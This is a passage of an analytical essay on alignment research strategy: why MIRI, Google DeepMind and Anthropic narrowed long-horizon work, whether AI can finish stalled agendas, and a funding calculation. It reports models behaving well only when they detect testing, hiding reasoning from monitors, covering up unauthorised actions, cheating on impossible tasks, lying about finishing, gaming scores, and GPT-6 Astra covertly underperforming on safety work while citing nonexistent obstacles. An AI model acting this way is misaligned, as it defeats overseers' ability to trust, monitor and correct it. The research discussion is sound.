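This is a good objection, because a long halt would remove the deadline. If time were the only problem, agent foundations should have become more valuable as MIRI's hopes for an international agreement rose. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, replied that MIRI was still open to alignment research, including research that would be useful only after a halt. But he said its leaders did not have "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the work existed. His reply is about how promising the agenda is, so it falls under poor results.

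MIRI could also have answered that a halt lasting decades would leave plenty of time to rebuild the field. That answer would be less convincing if the halt turned out to be short or fragile, because the researchers would spend part of it finding one another again.

MIRI's own staff did not all agree either. One staff member argued in early 2024 that research was still what MIRI did best. This person thought experience in agent foundations could help with theoretical frameworks for safety standards, which governments would need within a year or two.

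The commenter who was looking for a sponsor at first thought the closure a really bad move, and drafted an open letter arguing that theory of this kind should be ready for a period when AI could help finish it. Conversations with the team changed the commenter's mind. An independent group could set its own agenda and raise its own money, and would no longer be part of an organisation that had lost hope in its work. That seems right, but it assumes that other funders would be more hopeful, and in August Demski was still looking for a funder.

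### Reading a network like a program

The behaviour of a neural network depends on its weights, which are numbers that the training process sets automatically. A large model has trillions of them. When the model runs, each of its artificial neurons also produces a number, called an activation. Developers can look at every weight and activation but mostly can't tell what they mean, and mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out.

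*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the most ambitious aim of interpretability as reading a network the way people read a computer program. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online guide to AI safety research, breaks this into stages. Researchers divide the model into interacting parts, describe formally what each part computes, and then change the parts to check that the model's behaviour changes as predicted. If they could do this for a whole model, they might be able to predict how it would act in situations nobody had tested. That would come close to the reliable theory that the Los Alamos physicists had when they worried about igniting the atmosphere.

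Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This counted against the simplest hope, that each neuron would stand for one concept. The usual explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which the network stores concepts as combinations of neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Since 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs, a network can hold far more concepts than it has neurons, but no single neuron has a clear meaning.

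To find the combinations, researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of activations **x** and rewrites it as a sum of fixed patterns, or features:

**x** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Each **d** is a pattern across the neurons, and each *f* is that pattern's current strength. Training reduces the error while keeping nearly all the *f*s at zero, so that a person can hope to name the few active patterns. In 2023 this worked well on a very small model, but results on real language models were worse. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams got different features from the same model, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to the label.

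### Google DeepMind sets a two-week limit

In January 2025 about thirty researchers, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a long survey of the field's unsolved problems. Within two years Nanda and Lindsey had both announced that their teams no longer put full reverse-engineering first.

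Nanda and seven colleagues were the first to cut back, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025). They had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own work. They now choose a problem that matters for safety and look for a "proxy task", a test on today's models that measures their progress. They try the simplest methods first.

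The team's evidence of poor results comes mainly from sparse autoencoders, on which they spent much of 2024. They had measured progress by the error for a given number of active features. Some new designs lowered the error, but the team could not say how much this mattered, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. They learned more from testing a prediction that a classifier built from a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary one. The prediction turned out to be mostly false, so it did not meet Lakatos's demand for new predictions that prove true.

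The autoencoders were still useful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal or signs that a model plans ahead. The team gave them lower priority because it thought they did not justify the amount of work the field was putting into them.

In another example, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell unexpectedly to 0% with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at detecting when it was being tested, and behaved well when it did. Lindsey's team wrote a pair of contrasting prompts and used them to find a direction in the model's activations that represents being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this one pair of prompts. The researchers' very incomplete understanding of the model was enough for this purpose.

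Time matters less in Google DeepMind's decision than in MIRI's. The team thinks AGI is likely enough to arrive within two to five years that it favours work that pays off in that period, and it wants all its work to pay off within about ten. But it also thinks research progresses faster with frequent feedback, and would want to work that way even if AGI were 20 years off. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said the most ambitious vision of interpretability was probably dead. He saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking, because of technical and practical barriers.

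The team did not ask others to stop ambitious reverse-engineering, which it called one bet among several. It said that ideally some of the field should follow its curiosity, though team members disagree about how much. The team's own researchers can still explore, but they aim to know within about two weeks whether a direction is working. If they have found no useful test for their idea by the end of the period they set, the team advises extending it at most once. Researchers who see signs of progress may continue, and slower kinds of research get longer periods.

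Feyerabend would have said that two weeks is as arbitrary as any other limit. The team replies that the hard part is "figuring out which ideas are the great ones", and that a fixed date at least makes researchers decide whether to continue instead of drifting. This rule is sensible for a single experiment, but it is less clear that repeated decisions like this would ever lead to understanding a whole network.

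### Anthropic turns to work that pays off within 18 months

Anthropic's interpretability team had pursued full understanding for longer and more prominently. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved over the previous year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Most of the reasons he gives for the change are that particular jobs need doing now.

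One use of interpretability is to back up a safeguard that is getting weaker. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers or other AIs read it to catch bad intentions. This works only if the important thinking appears in the text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will have to look at the models' activations directly, and they will need interpretability researchers who know how to do that.

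Another job is to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

Results also played a part. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for this translation. One copy of a model turns a set of activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activations.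 Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

However, the training does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. The team checked its main examples with other methods. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but says they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

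The team is keeping some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training. This work now includes descriptions at a higher level than individual components. Detailed work on mechanisms was still appearing in August 2026, when Turner and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published a study of a one-layer language model. They examined a problem that would remain even if researchers had a perfect list of features. All the features share a narrow channel, so two that never occur together can seem strongly connected. Anyone who reads the weights like a program will find many such connections that do nothing useful. The model is tiny compared with the ones Anthropic sells, so this part of the agenda still had a long way to go.

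### Which motive the documents support

| Decision | Too little time | Poor results | More urgent uses for the same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2024 | Main stated reason | Needed for the argument about time | True of its leaders, not of the team |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Secondary; it would work this way even with 20 years left | Well documented | Yes, because newer models raise problems that suit the team's skills |
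| Anthropic, 2026 | Suggested by the 6-to-18-month horizon | Stated | Main stated reason |

The entry for Anthropic under "time" is the most uncertain, because a team would choose a horizon of 6 to 18 months if it expected transformative AI in 2028, but also if it had a backlog of urgent investigations and no view about dates.

Anthropic's main reason is that it needs its interpretability researchers for monitoring, but a rich company could hire others to continue the long-term work. Few people may be able to do either job. If enough people can, the company must also think the long-term work is worth less than its cost, which is a judgement about results.

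News about timelines should therefore affect the three decisions differently. If transformative AI now looked fifteen years further away, MIRI's stated reason would be much weaker, while Google DeepMind's would hardly change. Yet MIRI's decision is the hardest to undo. The two companies kept their researchers, who still work with model internals every day and could return to the old agenda fairly quickly. MIRI's theorists had to find other support, and a revival would have to start by bringing them back together.

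### The case for full interpretability

Richard Ngo, a researcher who works on theories of agency, objected to the Google DeepMind team's reasoning. In a comment on the post, he wrote that scientists who ask which work will have the most impact within ten years tend to steer away from important discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict what their theories would be good for before inventing them. He said his harshest criticism was for other parts of the field, but he worried that a new generation would give up on understanding intelligence before it knew what it was giving up, whereas researchers at MIRI had at least known what fundamental progress would feel like.

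Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. The team conceded that Ngo's side might be right about breakthroughs, but expected researchers to do too much curiosity-driven work anyway because they enjoy it. Newton's example also isn't evidence about speed, since no astronomer needed the *Principia* by a certain date.

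*A Pragmatic Vision* also holds that reverse-engineering should be judged, like any other method, by how well it does on practical tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay, argues that under this rule the work that survives is whatever beats simple methods on a benchmark, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. Early heliocentrism illustrates the danger. A patron who paid only for better predictions of planetary positions would have had no reason to support the theory until Kepler. The same patron would have been right, though, to pay for Tycho's instruments.

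In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued for the ambitious aim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to develop the idea of superposition. He now thinks that the field misread the evidence and that most neurons do have one main function. For example, a well-known neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars seems to detect a V shape that they share. In a language model, he found a neuron that responded to words with "pr", some Bengali text and strings of apparently random characters. When he translated the Bengali and decoded the strings, they turned out to be "pr" words too.

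He supports this with results from two models. InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early work, had almost no readable neurons in its last layer. When he retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, he estimates that about 90% of the units he examined have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

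Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that these last figures are not directly comparable, and Cammarata himself says that the percentages depend on where one sets the threshold for "one job". Some staff at OpenAI called the essay a historic moment, while several interpretability researchers thought it was merely fine. Mowshowitz considered it an important update, but one that gives no reason to think interpretability will soon be solved. Knowing what each neuron responds to is only a first step, because a model's behaviour depends on how millions of them interact. Cammarata expects each explanation to make the next one easier, as in a jigsaw puzzle, but he calls the hope that this will be most of what is needed "highly speculative".

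If he is right, two of the four causes of delay contributed. One was a missing instrument, since the early models and tools were poor. The other was that too few people looked at neurons directly, because the field had concluded that it had to untangle the network first. Cammarata had seen the cat-and-car images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what they had in common. Having more researchers study sparse autoencoders would not have led them to ask that question.

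His essay appeared ten months after Google DeepMind changed course and about two months before Anthropic announced that it had done so. Neither team had ruled out that the ambitious aim would work with more time, so the essay does not show that either was wrong, but it gives them something to test. One team could plant a hidden goal in a model, and another could look for it by reading the neurons as Cammarata proposes. If this method found goals that simpler methods miss, it would meet the standard set by Google DeepMind's team, which has said it would welcome any complex method that verifiably works.

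## Leaving unfinished research for AI to complete

MIRI stopped supporting agent foundations partly because its leaders doubted that people could get significant results in time. In a short LessWrong post from April 2025, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued that people may not have to finish such work themselves. If AI systems will soon do alignment research, an agenda that would take people decades could still guide their work. This challenges the second step of the argument from the deadline, because a stalled agenda would only have to get far enough for AI to continue it.

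### Nesov's argument

1. AI systems that can do alignment research, or greatly speed it up, may arrive before AI transforms the world.
2. Someone will have to choose what those systems work on, and people can only hand over a direction that they have already described clearly enough.
3. How far an AI can advance a line of research depends partly on how well people already understand it. So does anyone's ability to judge whether the AI should be working on it at all.
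4. Partial progress now therefore improves the instructions. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement.
5. So it can be reasonable to work on an agenda that people have no hope of finishing before the deadline.

The conclusion holds even if timelines are short. Nesov thought it applied most to agent foundations and decision theory, and less to interpretability, which may be useful soon. David Manheim agreed, and added that superintelligence could arrive long after the first roughly human-level AI, which would give some slow research time to become useful.

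The argument depends mostly on its first step, which requires a period when AI can do research that people could not finish but has not yet done anything catastrophic. Nesov does not estimate how long this period would last. AI could do a lot with an unfinished theory in two years, but if the period lasted only three weeks, even excellent instructions might be of little use.

### Who chooses the work

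Nikola Jurkovic replied that an agenda won't progress unless someone sets AI agents to work on it. Inside an AI company, this requires leaders who either respect the agenda or defer to agents that choose it. Jurkovic therefore advised researchers to put much of their effort into building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help. Jurkovic also advised them to put off engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easy, and to stay on good terms with the companies, which may want human experts to supervise large numbers of agents.

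John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the companies' leaders would hardly matter, because no company stays far ahead for long and outsiders can pursue their own agendas if at least one company sells access to a nearly state-of-the-art model. He thought outsiders should learn to use AI researchers well instead of trying to win over executives.

Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies have far more computing power than anyone else, and would turn much of it to their own research once AI could do research. An outsider's agenda might then move quickly and still fall behind, because alignment has to keep up with research that makes AI more capable. Wentworth doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold alignment research back. Thane Ruthenis suggested that companies might stop selling their best models to the public, for instance because criminals could use them for cyberattacks.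 If progress sped up, a model 90 days behind the best private one could be far less capable.

There is now some evidence for both sides. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models, which is roughly what Wentworth expected. But its own staff use AI on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and the heaviest users $23,000 or more. If the foundation's eight researchers used AI at the median rate for 250 days a year, it would cost $4.8 million. OpenAI also expects that computing power could matter more as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

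Wentworth is probably right about mathematical theory, which needs little beyond a good model. Teixeira's objection is stronger for research that requires training large models to test its ideas.

### A tenfold discount

Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, accepted that half a paper on decision theory would help a future AI more than no paper at all. But he thought short timelines make such work less useful, probably by a factor of ten, because researchers could spend the same hours making existing systems safer or working on policy.

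The tenfold cut is a guess, and it is compatible with much of what Nesov wrote. If a foundation thinks that, given plenty of time, an hour of theory would be worth twenty times as much as an hour of testing today's models, theory is still worth twice as much after the cut. If it thinks the ratio would be five, theory is worth half as much as testing after the cut, and the foundation should fund the testing. The title of Nesov's post is therefore too strong, though in the post itself Nesov claims only that it is reasonable to keep prioritising some slow research.

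Charbel-Raphaël also worried that today's research directions could be wrong and that passing them on to AI would entrench bad ideas. He would rather give future AI less but better guidance, perhaps about methods or verification. The history of science gives this worry some support. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium thought to carry light, despite a lack of evidence. An AI assistant told in 1880 to complete the theory of the aether would probably have produced many models based on the same mistake.

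### What AI had done by late 2026

Nesov wrote before there was much evidence about AI finishing hard research. The most striking evidence since comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But mathematicians had stated that problem exactly and studied it for more than 160 years, whereas a stalled research agenda may have neither a precise question nor much earlier work to build on.

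Results from inside the AI companies are more mixed. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run finished models. The company warned that part of the improvement may come from people changing which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). If an agent has an independent 46% chance of completing each task, it completes three in a row about one time in ten. A research agenda involves hundreds of tasks, so for now someone has to check the work along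 the way.

Anthropic published a different measure in September. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reported that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, up from none in February. "Leading" means Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Nesov expected unfinished agendas to be useful for writing such prompts.

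People still supplied most of the ideas. OpenAI staff who worked on the early training of GPT-6.2 Astra told the company that they had developed some ideas by talking with its coding agent. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited every idea they named to a person, though one researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists research judgement and experiment planning among the agents' weaknesses.

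### AI on alignment problems

Anthropic has also tried AI on alignment research itself. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, worked on training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it, as people will have to do with AI that is smarter than they are. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed:

gap recovered = (score with the method − weak model's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

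Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. But when the team applied one of the agents' better ideas to a model and training system that Anthropic uses for its products, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten measurable faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of these faults. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly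 150 attempts.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

These experiments also tested whether human direction helps, with conflicting results. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction. These agents improved faster and had better final results than agents without one, which soon settled on the same few methods. But Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs that began with a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 without one. The results may differ because a specific idea is a worse starting point than a broad direction. Wen and colleagues got much worse results when they had Claude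 write a list of specific ideas in advance. Chen and colleagues also used a newer model, which may need less guidance.

Chen and colleagues' agents had all read a survey of earlier research, so none worked without human help. When the team left out the survey in a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they did only one run with the survey and one without. This is weak evidence for Nesov, and it suggests that AI may gain more from a body of written work than from being told which idea to try. The problems in both studies also had many earlier papers and a numerical score, whereas agent foundations has a much smaller literature and no score.

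### Why proofs may be a poor guide

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy tasks, where experts may reasonably disagree about the answer. One fuzzy task is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a far more capable one. People are often systematically wrong about such questions.

In the five-and-ten problem, for example, a proof checker would accept every step of the program's reasoning, because the mistake is in the definition the program starts from. An AI as good at proofs as Claude could work out the consequences of any definition that theorists gave it, but someone would still have to judge whether the definition was right.

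In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan wrote on their site AI as Normal Technology that they saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

Since the final test of an alignment method may allow no second attempt, developers have to combine a lot of indirect evidence beforehand. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers could combine it incorrectly even if every study were sound. Imagine ten studies, each with a 20% chance of missing a hidden aim in a new model. If the studies are independent, all ten will miss it about one time in ten million. But if they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that an error in the theory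 makes every study miss the aim, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%. Copies of the same AI are likely to share assumptions because they share their training.

A stalled agenda may also contain a problem that has no solution as stated, and models have behaved badly when given impossible tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples.

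### If the AI researcher is misaligned

A commenter called Haiku objected in reply to Nesov that the AI people want as a research assistant is itself misaligned and untrustworthy. Mowshowitz made a related objection in October 2026, arguing that alignment is among the hardest things for an AI to get right, even if it means well, and that each generation of AI would amplify the mistakes of the one before.

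OpenAI has since found a model that did worse work on safety research. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the company's findings. Researchers had noticed that Astra, when given safety work, sometimes reported obstacles that did not exist. They then tested it on matched coding tasks, and it met about 16% of the hidden grading criteria when they described the work as capabilities research and about 10% when they described it as safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Commenting on the results, Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that Astra was acting strategically. A simpler explanation was that the model judged the tasks dubious but avoided refusing openly.

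The motive makes little difference to a foundation that hands its stalled agenda to a model like this. The foundation would get failed experiments with plausible explanations, as it already did from its eight researchers, and might wrongly conclude that the agenda was worthless. One precaution is to give the same problem to several models. An OpenAI project that had been stuck for days with Astra progressed quickly once the researchers switched to another model.

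The objection is much weaker where a computer can check the answer. People can accept a Lean proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, as long as they have read the statement it proves. For fuzzy questions, Nesov could correctly reply that earlier human work leaves less to the AI's judgement, but someone still has to notice when that judgement is bad.

### Which delays AI could shorten

Of the four causes of delay, a shortage of labor is the easiest for AI to reduce. Wen and colleagues' agents cost about $22 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Boston 25 News reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August. Using more agents does not shorten a series of steps that must be done in order, but using faster agents does.

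A large number of agents may also produce few distinct ideas. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach. A thousand agents trained on the field's papers might never have come up with Cammarata's question about the cats and cars. Chen and colleagues did get more original methods by rejecting any that an AI judge rated too familiar. The new winning method did much better than the old one in audits of power-seeking, but worse in audits of sycophancy.

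AI may be able to supply a missing result from another field if the result follows from published work, but not if it requires a new observation. Einstein's formula for Brownian motion used physics that was mostly in print by 1890, so an AI that had read it all might have found the formula years earlier. The same AI could not have worked out that radioactivity exists, because someone had to observe it. Alignment agendas that lack a piece of mathematics are therefore better candidates for AI to complete than those that lack facts about how future models behave.

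A missing instrument is an even harder problem, at least if the instrument is a more capable AI. Chen and colleagues' agents could try many ideas because each needed only about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The researchers expect some harder faults to appear only when a model works on its own for days, and each test for those faults will take much longer. Alignment research could therefore speed up and still fall behind capabilities research, which gets quicker feedback.

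AI could make slow acceptance worse. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If review takes a fifth of a project's time, speeding up everything else can never make the project more than five times as fast. This is largely not a problem for proofs, because a computer can check them. But if an AI wrote a thousand pages arguing that a model is safe, people would have to read them and decide whether they agreed.

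### What to hand over

If the foundation's researchers accept that they will not finish and spend another year preparing their agenda for AI, they should first state the open problems precisely enough that a stranger could recognise a solution. The five-and-ten problem is a good model, because any theory under which the program should take the five is plainly wrong. The researchers should be much less precise about the method, because Wen and colleagues' agents did so badly when they had to start from detailed ideas.

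They should also record what failed. Scientists usually publish only what worked, as Wen and colleagues point out, so others repeat the same dead ends. The foundation's two years of failed experiments could be among the most useful things it passes on, provided the researchers keep the code and data. AI systems are already good at using such material. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 they could reproduce a paper's results from its code and data about 20% of the time, and that fifteen months later they had almost no room left to improve on that test.

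The researchers' explanations of the failures are less trustworthy because they were written afterwards. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by having each agent write a short paper describing its method and reasons before seeing any results, and then freezing the text. If the foundation's team did the same in its last year, anyone who took over could see which of the team's predictions had come true.

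The hardest thing to provide is a way to check answers. The commenter Mis-Understandings thought this mattered most if AI help was coming soon, because nobody can safely hand off an approach they cannot verify. Even a numerical score may not be enough. Wen and colleagues' agents raised their scores in ways the team had not foreseen, such as changing one answer at a time and watching the score to learn which answers were correct. Chen and colleagues scored their agents on three to five tests for each fault and hid another test from them. When they used only one test for scoring, the improvements did not carry over to new tests. Researchers working on detecting hidden aims could leave behind models with planted aims, some of them kept secret. Those working on pure theory may have nothing better to leave than a list of cases that a good theory must get right.

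The foundation could test a handover before relying on one. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an AI the notes, code and meeting records of a completed project and measuring how well it continues the work, compared with the people who did it. The project has to be recent enough that the AI did not learn the outcome in training. The foundation could also give its own agenda to today's best models. At the price Wen and colleagues paid, 800 hours of work would cost about $18,000, far less than a year's grant for eight people. If the agents solved one of the stated problems, that would be better evidence for the agenda than anything from the past two years. If they made no progress, the foundation would not know whether the problem was the agenda, the notes or the models, but it could afford to try again with the next model.

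## When persistence pays before a deadline: a worked calculation

A stalled agenda deserves another grant if it can still produce a working method, the method would arrive in time, and the money has no better use. The foundation can estimate each condition numerically. The inputs below are illustrative, so they cannot settle whether to renew, but they show which disagreements would change the answer.

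### A simple model

Let *q* be the chance that the agenda can recover at all, however long people work on it. If it can, suppose that recovery takes *m* years on average and is no more likely in one year than in another. The chance that it happens within *t* years is then

1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

AI companies also need a year to adopt the method, so if transformative AI arrives in eight years, the researchers have seven.

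The arrival dates come from Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution: 28% in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Counting from December 2026, the middles of those three terms are roughly 1, 4 and 8 years away, and the calculation uses 20 years for anything later.

Prout's hypothesis recovered 53 years after Stas's verdict, with the discovery of isotopes, and atomism recovered about 15 years after its low point. A mean recovery time *m* of 50 years therefore represents a slow historical recovery, and an *m* of 10 years is faster than either case.

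| Arrival | Probability | Years left for research | Chance of recovery in time, *m* = 50 | Chance of recovery in time, *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 28% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 years | 35% | 3 | 6% | 26% |
| 8 years | 13% | 7 | 13% | 50% |
| 20 years | 24% | 19 | 32% | 85% |
| Weighted average | | | 11% | 36% |

The foundation still has to multiply both figures by *q*, the chance that the agenda is recoverable. If it thinks that chance is one in five, the results are about 2% and 7%.

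Most of the chance of a recovery before the deadline comes from the latest date, 20 years out. That case has a probability of only 24%, but it accounts for two-thirds of the total when *m* is 50 and 57% when *m* is 10, so counting on a slow recovery mostly means betting that transformative AI will arrive late.

### What a late success is worth

A method that arrives in 19 years may not fit the AI systems of that time. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord called this nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. He thought that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because it might address the wrong risk, someone else might do it anyway, or later tools might make it easy. The experts he cited expected roughly human-level AI around 2040 or 2050,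 so he was looking about as far ahead as the 20-year case does.

If the foundation counts success in the 20-year case at a tenth of its value, the 11% falls to 4.5% and the 36% to 18%. A tenth is probably too low for a general theory of agents and about right for a tool for interpreting one kind of neural network.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives another reason to weight the dates differently. Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future without one would go well. Two people at Forethought separately estimated how good that future would be if AI fully automated AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. On a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future, one gave 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and the other gave 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both rated 2035 highest. Early automation makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power, and late automation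 gives authoritarian governments more influence.

If the foundation multiplies each row of the table by these estimates, placing the four-year case halfway between 2027 and 2035, the 20-year case still accounts for between 53% and 59% of the value when *m* is 50. But the estimates are uncertain. Forethought described some of the inputs as illegible guesses and said its researchers might have ranked the earliest date first on another day.

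Forethought also gives funders and researchers different advice about preventing takeover. Experienced people who can start now should probably plan for short timelines, because there is little time to train anyone else. Funders should plan for timelines nearer 2035, because new organisations take years to absorb large sums. By this reasoning, the foundation could be right to want slow research done even if its own eight researchers would be more useful on something urgent.

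### AI help and shorter timelines

The table assumes that only people do the research. Suppose AI takes over part of the work, as Nesov suggested, and adds nine research-years to every row. These come early in the final year, which the model had set aside for adoption. The chance at *m* = 50 then rises from 11% to 26%, and the 20-year case accounts for only 40% of that chance.

Nine research-years is a generous assumption for the one-year case, because the help would have to arrive within months. Without that help in the one-year case, the 26% falls to 21%.

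Timelines may also be shorter than they were in March. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows down. The lower half of the next table assigns a 50% chance to arrival in one year, 35% to four years, 10% to eight and 5% to twenty. The 50% is the middle of that range, and the other percentages are guesses.

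| | *m* = 50 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| March timelines | 11% | 36% |
| March timelines with AI help | 26% | 74% |
| Shorter timelines | 5% | 18% |
| Shorter timelines with AI help | 21% | 67% |

Many people in the field would not go this far. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that most still thought extreme risks were a few years away rather than a few months. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is an easier milestone, somewhat below 50%.

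For a slow agenda, the chance of a late arrival matters more than how the remaining probability is split among the earlier dates. Suppose the 50% for next year is right, but the other three dates keep their old proportions, so the 20-year case gets 17% instead of 5%. The result at *m* = 50 is then 8% instead of 5%, so two forecasters who agree about 2027 can still give the foundation quite different reasons to persist.

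### Research that has to happen in order

The formula overstates the chance that serial work succeeds early, because it assumes a recovery could come as soon as next month. Suppose the agenda needs five results, each taking two years on average, and researchers must finish each one before starting the next. The mean is still ten years, but the chance of finishing within three years drops from 26% to 2%. The chance of finishing within 19 years rises from 85% to 96%, because a series of steps is less likely to take an extremely long time than a single event with the same mean.

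Overall, the 36% falls to 27% on the March timelines, and the 18% falls to 8% on the shorter ones. If each of the five steps takes ten years, the 11% falls to about 1%. Nine research-years from many AI agents working in parallel would not reverse this drop.

Ord treated serial depth as a reason to do some research early, but it was the factor he was least certain of. The examples he knew from business suggested that people need to start only a couple of years ahead. *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)* argues that serial depth is a reason to do less of such research if only five years may be left, because work that needs many hours in sequence then has a lower expected value. The two arguments are compatible, since the long series of steps in agent foundations was a good reason to begin it in 2013 and is now a reason to doubt that five more years would finish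 it.

### Why *q* is hard to estimate

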